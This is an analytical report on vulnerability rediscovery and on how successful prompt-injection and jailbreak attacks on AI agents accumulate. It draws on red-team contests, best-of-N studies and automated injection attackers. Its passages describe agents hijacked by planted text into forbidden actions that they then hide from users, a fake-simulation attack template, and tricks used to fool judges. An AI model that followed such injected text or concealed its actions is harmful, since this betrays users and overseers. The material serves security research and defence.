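### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla assumed that each remaining vulnerability is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance that someone finds a particular vulnerability in a given year (rediscovery) therefore equals the fraction of remaining vulnerabilities found that year (depletion). His pooled curve gives 22 per cent for both, which he considered an overestimate.

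The link does not hold if some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others, because everyone may keep finding the same easy ones while the number of difficult ones hardly falls. Ozment gave several reasons to expect such overlap. Bug hunters use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. When a new class of flaw becomes known, many hunters look for it in the same popular products at the same time. In three months of 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries.

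Ozment measured how often rediscovery happens by going through Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited outside reporters, he confirmed that 14, or 7.7 per cent, had been found independently by at least two people. This was probably an undercount, because a second finder could earn credit only while Microsoft was still working on the patch, usually for less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every one.

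Two studies in 2017 covered longer periods and reached very different figures. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that independent finders discover 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, studied about 200 previously secret vulnerabilities that a private group had stockpiled along with the code to exploit them. After a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7 per cent of a typical stockpile.

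Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected the largest data set for *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), with 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 on Firefox. They removed repeat reports by the same person. In stable releases, the versions that most people use, 8.63 per cent of Chromium vulnerabilities and 9.27 per cent of Firefox vulnerabilities had more than one finder.

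| Evidence | Who could be the second finder | Time allowed | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins | Another credited reporter | Until the patch, usually under 3 months | 7.7% |
| Browsers, Android and OpenSSL | Another reporter | 1 year | 15–20% |
| Private stockpile | Anyone who published the flaw | 1 year | 5.7% |
| Chromium stable releases | Another reporter | Mostly until the repair, 81 days on average | 8.6% |
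| Firefox stable releases | Another reporter | Mostly until the repair, 74 days on average | 9.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much time is allowed for rediscovery. At a constant pace, hunters who rediscovered 8.6 per cent of vulnerabilities in 81 days would rediscover about 33 per cent in a year. But Atefi and colleagues found that the pace slows, with rediscoveries clustering in the first days after the original report and then continuing at a low rate for a long time. They concluded that the supply of easy vulnerabilities is limited, while others may stay hidden for years. The yearly figure for Chromium must therefore lie between 9 and 33 per cent, which is consistent with the estimate by Herr and his co-authors.

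RAND's figure depends partly on which vulnerabilities it covers. A group that stockpiles exploits has no use for flaws that others will soon find, so the ones it keeps tend to be harder to find. The figure also leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet about it.

The share of flaws found more than once also depends on how many people are searching. In Chromium's development releases, which mainly testers use, more than one person found only 4.3 per cent of vulnerabilities. But just 198 outside hunters had reported flaws in those releases, compared with 1,297 for stable releases, and developers fixed the flaws in 12 days on average instead of 81. After allowing for the number of hunters and the time they had, Atefi and colleagues concluded that vulnerabilities are easier to find in development releases, despite the lower rate.

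These studies counted researchers who reported or published a flaw. They didn't measure how often attackers find the same flaws as defenders, and attackers may look elsewhere. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that criminals or spies had exploited. The 37 in Chromium were more often of high severity than those that outside bounty hunters reported, and all of them affected stable releases, compared with 79 per cent of the hunters' reports. The comparison is rough because there are so few cases, but it suggests that bounty hunters and attackers find only some of the same flaws.

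### What an early repair is worth

A rediscovery rate supplies the number that was missing from the stopping rule, the saving from each fault found. Suppose attackers have an 8 per cent chance each year of finding a certain vulnerability, and that an attack through it would cost the organisation $500,000. Repairing it one year earlier than would otherwise have happened is worth:

0.08 × $500,000 = $40,000

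Finding and repairing the vulnerability is worthwhile if it costs less than $40,000. The repair would be worth $28,500 at RAND's rediscovery rate and $100,000 at a rate of 20 per cent. If only one in ten of the people who rediscover a flaw is an attacker, the $40,000 falls to $4,000. If the developers were going to replace the code in three months, the repair prevents only three months of risk and is worth about $10,000.

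The calculation treats each vulnerability as a separate source of loss, which suits an organisation that suffers many small attacks but is misleading for one that fears a single disaster. Rescorla cites an argument by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, that a large number of obscure vulnerabilities favours the attacker, who needs only one, while the defender has to find them all. If a system has 100 vulnerabilities, each with an independent 8 per cent chance of discovery within a year, attackers are almost certain to find at least one in that time, even after ten are repaired. If the system has only five, the chance is 34 per cent, and repairing four reduces it to 8 per cent. A repair therefore does far more to prevent a first break-in when few vulnerabilities are left.

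### Firefox in 2026

By 2025, the rate at which people found security bugs in Firefox looked stable. Mozilla paid bounties to outside hunters, its own staff attacked the browser daily, and it fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in most months. The count could have stayed steady because Firefox had too many bugs for hunters to reduce the total much, or because they had reached the limit of what their methods could find.

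In early 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities. The model scanned nearly 6,000 files and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high-severity, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Including bugs from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in all of 2025.

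Many of these flaws were in code that people had been searching for years. One was 15 years old and another 20. A third was in a component that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively, meaning they had fed it large numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Mozilla's staff said an elite human researcher could have found every bug they had seen. But there had never been enough elite researchers to go through all the code.

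A growth model fitted to a discovery curve estimates how many flaws the people and tools that produced the data can find. A curve fitted to Firefox's findings in 2025 would have estimated what fuzzers and human hunters could find. The monthly count then rose about fifteenfold when a new kind of searcher arrived. A curve that flattens may mean that few flaws are left, or only that the current searcher is unlikely to find more.

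Mozilla staff wrote that "the defects are finite" in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, and they expected defenders to be able to find them all. Any program of finite length has a finite number of defects, so this prediction depends on defenders finding the existing defects faster than developers add new ones. There is no evidence yet that they can. In May, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not found all the hidden bugs and were still scanning only selected parts of the code. They planned to scan each new change as developers submitted it, which would at least catch some new flaws before they entered the codebase.

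The clearest sign of lasting progress was in the logs of the AI models' failed attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that contains a compromised web page. Outside researchers had previously escaped it by tampering with shared templates for JavaScript objects. Mozilla had since locked those templates by default instead of fixing the escapes one at a time, and the models' many attempts to use the same method failed.

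Many of the 271 repairs may have prevented no attack. The count refers to individual defects, which Mozilla grouped into far fewer entries in the public list of vulnerabilities. Mozilla rates bugs as high severity based on symptoms such as memory errors, and its staff generally don't check whether an attacker could exploit them. An attacker would usually have to combine several bugs. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to write working exploits for the flaws the model had found, it succeeded in two cases after several hundred runs, and only with the sandbox and some other protections removed.

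### AI and the chance of rediscovery

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested whether a searcher using a different model would find the same flaws as Mythos. They used six bugs, none in Firefox, that Anthropic had credited to Mythos or that they themselves had linked to it from public evidence. They gave three other models the file or files containing each bug, without describing it, and let each model try three times per bug. Only 6 of the 54 attempts identified the right bug.

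The six successes behind the 11 per cent average were all on two of the six bugs. Four were on a FreeBSD bug, where the program copies data of a length the attacker chooses into a fixed-size space. GPT-5.5 found that bug in all three of its attempts. The other two successes were on one of the bugs in a video-processing library. No model found any of the remaining four bugs in nine attempts at each. This resembles the pattern in Atefi and colleagues' data, where some flaws are easy for everyone and others are hard for nearly everyone. Using a single rediscovery rate for all flaws would therefore understate the value of repairing the easy ones early and overstate it for the hard ones.

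The benchmark is too small and too specific to estimate a rate for attackers. A real attacker would have to find the right file first, which makes the task harder, but could also run thousands of attempts and use newer models. The identity of one model is also in some doubt, because the identifier given for "Claude Opus 4.7" contains a date in May 2025. The test also doesn't measure what attackers would find if they used the same model as the defender. They would presumably find many of the same flaws, since shared tools were one of Ozment's explanations for rediscovery.

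More people are searching for flaws, or at least submitting reports. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe how AI tools flooded bounty programmes with low-quality submissions. The bounty platform Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334 per cent in three weeks, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty in January 2026 after a surge in AI-generated reports. Bad reports don't raise the true rate of rediscovery, but good reports have increased too. Mozilla fixed 41 externally reported bugs in April 2026, more than its usual monthly total from all sources a year earlier. Oyama and colleagues also cite evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic, when an influx of researchers produced a disproportionate rise in valid duplicate reports. More searchers should mean more rediscovery. However, some platforms'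 new restrictions could favour attackers, who don't have to file reports.

There is less evidence about the attackers themselves. The Next Web reported that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three out of ten tries. It also reported that unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. These reports show that AI can do some of an attacker's work and that access controls can fail, but they don't show how many more vulnerabilities attackers now find. An increase could make testing much more valuable. If AI effectively tripled the number of attackers searching, the 8 per cent yearly chance in the earlier example would rise to about 22 per cent, and repairing the vulnerability a year early would be worth about $110,000 instead of $40,000.

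## Do successful attacks on AI agents become harder to find?

People looking for security flaws took years to reduce the number in OpenBSD's old code, and nobody recorded how hard they looked. The records for AI agents cover a much shorter period, but the best of them include failed attempts. The two largest come from public contests in which Gray Swan paid people to attack agents built on leading models. These records show how the number of successful attacks grew with the number of attempts, but it is harder to tell from them whether the attackers were running out of weaknesses to find.

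### Two contests

The first contest, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In each scenario, an agent had a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants had to make it do a specific forbidden thing. For example, one agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' files, and participants had to get it to reveal someone else's file. In some scenarios they talked to the agent directly, and in others they planted text in the data its tools fetched.

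Dziemian and colleagues reported on the second contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in March 2026. The contest allowed only planted text, and in nearly every scenario the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

| | 2025 challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
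|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

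The figures for the first contest come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and results that Gray Swan published in May 2025. The two columns don't show a trend, because the scenarios, rules and models all changed.

Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in both contests. By August 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 5, the subject of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI, whose GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were in the second contest, had reached GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections seldom worked on that model, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. Participants in 2025 had also succeeded more often with planted text, at an average rate of 27.1 per cent, than with direct attacks, at 5.7 per cent.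 These averages cannot be simple shares of all attempts, since only about 3.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, so the gap between them is more informative than their size.

### How the organisers counted a success

The 2025 challenge judged each entry with a short program that checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, a vote by three language models on whether it had broken the rule, or both. A participant who disagreed with a rejection could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some entries passed that should not have. One agent was supposed to refuse to write French, and a participant got past the judge by having the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another attack was supposed to count only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin. A participant told the agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so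 it charged ten times the price, believing this was fair.

The rules also affected what people tried. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned automated tools and gave each participant points only for their first success against each model in each scenario. Most of the prize money went to people with many of these first successes, with smaller bonuses for being first to break a model in every scenario of a week's batch. Participants therefore had little reason to look for a second way to break an agent they had already broken. Five of them tied for first place with 924 successes each, which equals 21 models times 44 scenarios, so they had probably run out of targets that would earn points.

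In the second contest, one judge checked the agent's actions and another scored how well its final reply concealed those actions, from 0 to 10. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges. The organisers hid the models' names and varied which model each participant saw first, so that famous models would not attract all the attacks. They removed only exact duplicates, so a copy with a single comma changed still counted.

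Besides having inside knowledge of each scenario, participants could try again as often as they liked. At Gray Swan's request, developers also turned off the input and output filters on some of the models. But participants had only one exchange in which to take over the agent, while a criminal might build up to an attack over several. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit only for one-exchange attacks.

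### Straight lines

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) plotted the running total of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. All 13 lines were roughly straight. Attacks succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and about once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither rate dropped much during the contest. They reported "no sign of a plateau" and concluded that more effort always produced more successes.

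That conclusion helps anyone estimate how much effort an attacker needs. An attacker who is content to repeat what works can expect the thousandth success to take about as much effort as the tenth. But the lines don't show that agents have an almost unlimited supply of weaknesses.

Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, and each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of exploiting any given one of them. About 2 per cent of attempts then succeed. If nobody repairs anything, the expected totals are:

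| Attempts | Successful attacks | Different weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 8.6 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 9.8 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 10.0 |

The total number of successful attacks rises linearly with the number of attempts because a weakness can still be exploited after someone finds it. Yet after 2,000 attempts, almost no new weaknesses remain to be found. The total would rise at the same rate for a model with a thousand weaknesses, each a hundred times harder to exploit.

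The Goel-Okumoto curve flattens because developers repair each fault as testers find it. The paper describes no such repairs during the contest, and the organisers shared attacks with developers so that they could improve their defences. If there were no repairs, we would expect a constant success rate whether the agents had few weaknesses or many, so the straight lines are not evidence for or against the depletion of weaknesses.

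At least 94 per cent of the contest's 8,648 successful attacks came after someone had already succeeded against the same model in the same scenario. Thirteen models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 pairs, and each pair can have only one first success. In the 2025 challenge the figure is at least 98 per cent. Many of these later successes may have exploited a different weakness from the first, but finding out would require sorting the attacks by technique.

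The success rate could also have stayed level because two opposing effects cancelled out, which a single line for each model would not show. Participants learned what worked, which should have raised the rate, but those who had beaten the easy scenarios may have moved on to harder ones, which should have lowered it.

### Jumps and the people behind them

For some models, attacks suddenly began to succeed more often. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign 70B, this happened somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when templates appeared that worked on many targets with only small changes.

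In the most successful template, the attacker told the model that everything around it was a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. The researchers found 63 nearly identical successes of this kind, all from one participant, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the next four templates also each came from a single participant.

These jumps make it hard to forecast from early results. A team that stopped after 4,000 attempts on one of these models would have measured the success rate just before it rose. A single idea also produced dozens of successes, which violates the independence assumption in the growth models. An apparent plateau can be just as misleading. SecAlign's line went flat midway through the contest because participants had trouble connecting to the model.

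The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, made roughly 88 per cent of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The 2025 challenge was less lopsided, but the top ten of its almost 2,000 participants still had at least 14 per cent of all successes.

The discovery curves therefore mostly describe what a few dozen skilled people did over three weeks. The contest's results might have looked quite different without the person who thought of the simulation template. A company that hires five testers faces even more of this uncertainty, because two equally long campaigns against an unchanged agent could have very different results depending on who does the testing.

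The skew probably does not explain the differences between models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models that failed more often did not have noticeably more.

### The scenarios nobody broke

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an article from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack on every model. With thousands of attempts on each model, finding one is relatively easy, so the number of scenarios in which a model failed is a better indicator of what was left to find.

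Dziemian and colleagues report that participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13, and nobody succeeded in the other 24 (65 per cent).

Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts had been spread evenly and each had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, each scenario would have had about a 20 per cent chance of remaining unbroken. About seven scenarios would then have remained unbroken, but 24 did. The attempts were not spread evenly, so some of the 24 may have received few of them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

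Successes in general did not become harder to get, because participants could keep repeating the easy ones. First successes in new scenarios probably did become harder to get, because the scenarios left at the end were mostly the hard ones, which can happen without anyone fixing the agents.

### Repeated attempts on fixed targets

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a formula. The study covered chatbots and used harmful requests that a model should refuse. An attacker keeps sending altered versions of one request until the model complies.

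The model assumes that each target has a fixed chance θ of giving way on any attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that the target is still unbroken after n attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Some targets have a high θ and others have one close to zero. Feng and colleagues describe this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two shape parameters, α and β. Averaging over all the targets gives:

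share unbroken after n attempts ≈ C · n^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. The approximation is good once n is more than about 20, for α and β in the usual range.

After n attempts, most targets with θ well above 1/n have been broken, and most with θ well below 1/n have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of targets with θ below 1/n. In a beta distribution, the share below a small number x is proportional to x^α. Setting x to 1/n shows why the unbroken share falls roughly as n^(−α).

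A small α means that many targets are very hard to break. Halving the unbroken share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many when α is 0.5. In that case, if 40 of 100 targets are unbroken after 100 attempts each, about 20 will remain after 400 and about 10 after 1,600. When α is close to zero, each doubling of the attempts breaks about the same number of new targets for a long time, as in the late stages of the Musa-Okumoto curve.

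Feng and colleagues estimated α for three automated attackers on two models. The first attacker scrambles and changes letters at random, the second has learned to add misleading text to the end of a request, and the third is a reasoning model that rewrites it. Two different judges scored the replies, making 12 combinations in all. These four used the same judge:

| Attacker | Model attacked | α | Attempts needed to halve the unbroken share |
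|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 1.6 times as many |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 2 times |
| Random letter changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 6.5 times |
| Added text | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 76 times |

The attacker that adds text succeeded on nearly every request against Llama 3.1 8B, because its developers had trained it on an earlier Llama model, but it soon ran out of easy targets on GPT-4.1-mini. There it did better than random letter changes with one attempt per request, but by 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it. A red team that compared the two on one attempt per request would therefore have chosen the weaker attacker for a longer campaign.

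### How good the predictions were

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, for every combination of attacker and model. They then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their preferred method multiplies the share with no success after 100 attempts by (100/1,000)^α.

A simpler method assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate. If all 100 attempts at a request failed, this method predicts that every later attempt will fail too. Its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, compared with 1.66 for the beta model.

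For example, random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini actually succeeded for 92.6 per cent of requests within 1,000 attempts. The simpler method predicted 77.2 per cent and the beta model 89.4 per cent. The beta model's largest error was six percentage points, for the same attacker and model with the other judge. Its errors were usually underestimates of attack success, and growth models for ordinary software often erred in the same optimistic direction.

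Feng and colleagues also used the formula to predict how many attempts per request it would take to break 95 per cent of the requests. In three cases, using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The beta distribution did not always fit. It passed a statistical check for nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline for one and failed for two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to too many requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. They also offer a version of the model in which some targets can never be broken, so the success rate levels off below 100 per cent.

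These are good results for a forecast ten times beyond the data, but the test conditions favored the forecast. The 100 attempts and the correct answers came from the same pool, and the attackers never learned from their failures. This nearly guarantees that attempts are independent, as the forecasting model assumes. The participant with the simulation template broke this assumption, and so would any automated attacker that revises its drafts. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini were also small and old when the paper appeared, and neither had tools or memory.

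### Applying the formula to agents

These sources include no comparable test on agents, but the Opus 4.5 results give a rough idea of what the formula would imply. If α is about 0.2, a beta distribution with an average success rate of 0.5 per cent leaves about 24 of 37 scenarios unbroken after 320 attempts each. Breaking half of those 24 would then take more than 30 times as many attempts. The calculation assumes that attempts were spread evenly and that attackers didn't learn, and neither was true of the contest. It also assumes that all 24 scenarios could be broken, which may not be the case. A few hundred attempts cannot distinguish a scenario that is impossible to break from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

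An attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks has a much easier task. The 2025 challenge's organisers selected 4,700 strong attacks from the successful ones and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. The models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. If α were 0.5, about a third of the scenarios unbroken after one attack would still be unbroken after ten.

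So α depends on the attacker and the judge as well as the model. A red team that measures a slow decline with its own methods has not shown that an attacker with a better collection of attacks would be equally slow. The models in that test, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were current in spring 2025, and its results can't be applied to their successors without rerunning the attacks.

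### Running out of time or running out of weaknesses

A search that finds nothing may have covered everything or stopped too soon. In the contests, there was no way to tell which. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that can sometimes tell the difference, for chatbots whose inner workings are open to inspection.

A language model writes its reply one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece from several with different probabilities, so the possible replies to a prompt form a branching tree. The search first samples ten ordinary replies. If none is harmful, it explores the tree, starting with the branches that look most likely to lead to a harmful answer and ignoring replies below a chosen probability. It stops when it finds a harmful reply, has explored every branch above that probability, or reaches a ten-minute limit.

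Lin and colleagues ran the search on eight open models with 128 harmful prompts. The longer it ran, the more harmful replies it found from every model. By the end, it had succeeded on 95 per cent of prompts for Vicuna, a model from 2023, but on only 24 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 7 per cent for Llama 2. These models are old and the prompts involved no tools, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

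As with Firefox, the number of findings depended heavily on the searcher. Lin and colleagues gave plain random sampling the same amount of text to process as the guided search. For Llama 3.1 8B, random sampling succeeded on 12 per cent of prompts, half as many as the guided search. A team using only random sampling would have had no sign of the additional successes that the guided search found.

A search that finds nothing is often inconclusive. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search found nothing on 97 of the 128 prompts. It explored every branch on only eight of those and ran out of time on the other 89. The larger Llama 3.1 70B had fewer branches to explore, and the search explored them all on 58 of the 111 prompts where it found nothing.

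## How many different weaknesses lie behind the successful attacks?

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced 8,648 successful attacks. To estimate depletion, an analyst has to know how many different weaknesses those attacks exploited and how often each one came up. The organisers treated two attacks as different unless they matched exactly, so their count can keep growing as people reword old attacks. A count of techniques is much smaller and levels off when attackers run out of ideas. Depletion concerns the count of weaknesses, which shows how many repairs the developer still has to make.

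Techniques and weaknesses don't match up one to one. In the invoice example, two of the three techniques exploited the same flaw in the email tool, so one repair would stop both. One technique can also exploit several weaknesses. A message that pretends to come from the user's manager might work through both email and a shared calendar, and the developer might have to fix each tool separately. If the flaw lies in the model's training, nobody can point to the faulty part, and developers may learn which attacks share a weakness only by retraining the model and seeing which attacks stop working. Researchers have mostly counted techniques rather than weaknesses, because they can identify a technique from the text of an attack.

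### More attacks, less protection

Developers often train an agent's model on attacks that have succeeded against it. If each of those attacks exposed a separate weakness, training on more of them should protect the agent better. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both are language models that learn by trial and error to write indirect injections, earning a reward whenever the target agent obeys one.

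The attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer each practised on 560 tasks against an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith broke 69 per cent of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the agent on each collection, then tried three attacks that neither copy had seen in training. One attack did not adapt, and the other two learned from their failures over about 250 attempts per task. On 40 new tasks, the strongest attack succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5 per cent of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

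They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. In reward training, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. In imitation training, it learns to copy what it did when there was no attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
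|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

PISmith's collection was the larger one for both models, but it gave better protection in only one of the four setups. Three of the gaps are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 could be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time if the two sets of results were independent. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Simpler attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen agent on all 40 tasks, so the percentages don't describe agents in general. The experiment is decent evidence that thousands of extra successes can fail to add protection, but weak evidence that they do harm.

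### Measuring variety

He and colleagues suspected that the attackers were repeating themselves. An attacker that earns the same reward for a repeat as for a new idea has no incentive to look for new ideas. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

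The researchers therefore built a measure meant to ignore wording. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it draws the agent away from the user's request, leaving out the details of the task. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds 32 building blocks and roughly reconstructs each description from only a few of them. To score a new attack, the software picks the blocks that match it best, and another language model grades how fully those blocks explain how it works. The score runs from 0, for an attack unlike anything in the collection, to 1, for one the collection explains completely.

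After every 25 training steps, the researchers built a new set of blocks from all the successes so far and scored it on a family of attacks that neither attacker had seen. If the attackers kept finding relevant new techniques, the scores should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or drifted down after the first 50 of its 250 steps. The researchers suggest that repeats of a few techniques may have crowded out rarer ones in the 32 blocks. They chose 32 after also considering 16 and 64, so it is not a count of techniques.

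They then trained a third attacker that earned extra reward for successes the existing blocks explained badly. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, and training on its attacks gave the best protection in all four setups. The strongest attack then succeeded on between one and eight of the 40 tasks. But this attacker also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so either variety or quantity could explain the better protection. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement. The scores also came from one of the three families of attacks used to test the agents, so the link between coverage and protection may be less general than it looks.

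### A catalogue of techniques

A score between 0 and 1 can show whether variety is growing, but counting techniques requires an agreed list. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes one called PIAtlas, which sorts attacks by how the attacker builds the text, not by how the text reaches the agent or what the attacker wants. Its six classes are the things an attacker can still change after settling on a request: the instruction itself, where the text seems to come from, how easy it is to inspect, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes and the form of reply it demands. These classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

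Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. Most templates mixed techniques, with a median of three each. The total therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Unit | Number in the same collection |
|---|---|
| Classes | 6 |
| Techniques | 33 |
| Distinct combinations of techniques | 631 |
| Templates | 4,663 |

The labels are fairly consistent. In a sample of 300, agreement between the language model's labels and the first author's was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the first author helped design the categories, so this doesn't show that people who hadn't would sort attacks the same way. Older schemes differ from one another. Among 44 of them, one lists 29 techniques and another only five.

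Software can group attacks without a list, but the result depends on the software. When Damianakis and Psounis let a clustering program choose the number of groups, it made 2, 4 or 16, depending on how another model had represented the text. In two of the three cases, it left at least 70 per cent of the templates ungrouped. Their preferred method sorted the templates into ten groups, but these still reflected each benchmark's conventions. Templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques almost never ended up in the same group.

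### Success rate and coverage

A red team can succeed often against an agent while exploiting only a few weaknesses. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) used their catalogue to measure separately how often attacks succeed and how many different ways they succeed. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, can write an attack for every sub-technique in the catalogue and then rework the failures. It can also start from one strong attack and keep rewriting it. The researchers compared these strategies on about 950 scenarios against an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B, with up to 529 attempts per scenario.

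| | Rewriting one strong attack | Sweeping the list |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques that worked within 100 attempts per scenario | 20 | 24 |
| Techniques that worked within 529 attempts per scenario | 20 | 31 |

A team that used only the rewriting strategy would have seen its count of techniques level off after 100 attempts per scenario. It might have concluded that about 20 techniques worked on this agent, when at least 11 more did. As with Firefox, the count leveled off because of the searcher's limits.

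Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, which counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability. A search that explored new attacks succeeded less often than one that refined known attacks (40.0 per cent against 45.5 per cent), but it found 81 vulnerabilities rather than 24.

AutoPI's sweep has an advantage because it is scored with the same list of techniques that guides it. To limit this, the researchers had a language model label every attack without telling it which attacker had written it. They also compared samples of equal size, since a larger set of successes will usually contain more techniques. In samples of 98 successes, the sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 14.9 for AutoPI's rewriting strategy and 20.4 for PIMiner, the best of the three rival systems. When the researchers ignored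 the list and measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning, PIMiner roughly matched the sweep on one measure and beat it on another. The gap between AutoPI's two strategies is therefore more convincing than the sweep's lead over rival systems.

Damianakis and Psounis didn't train an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so they haven't shown that its wider coverage gives better protection. The count also becomes unreliable when few attacks succeed. The sweep broke only six of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model. The nine techniques counted there are weak evidence of how many would work with a longer search.

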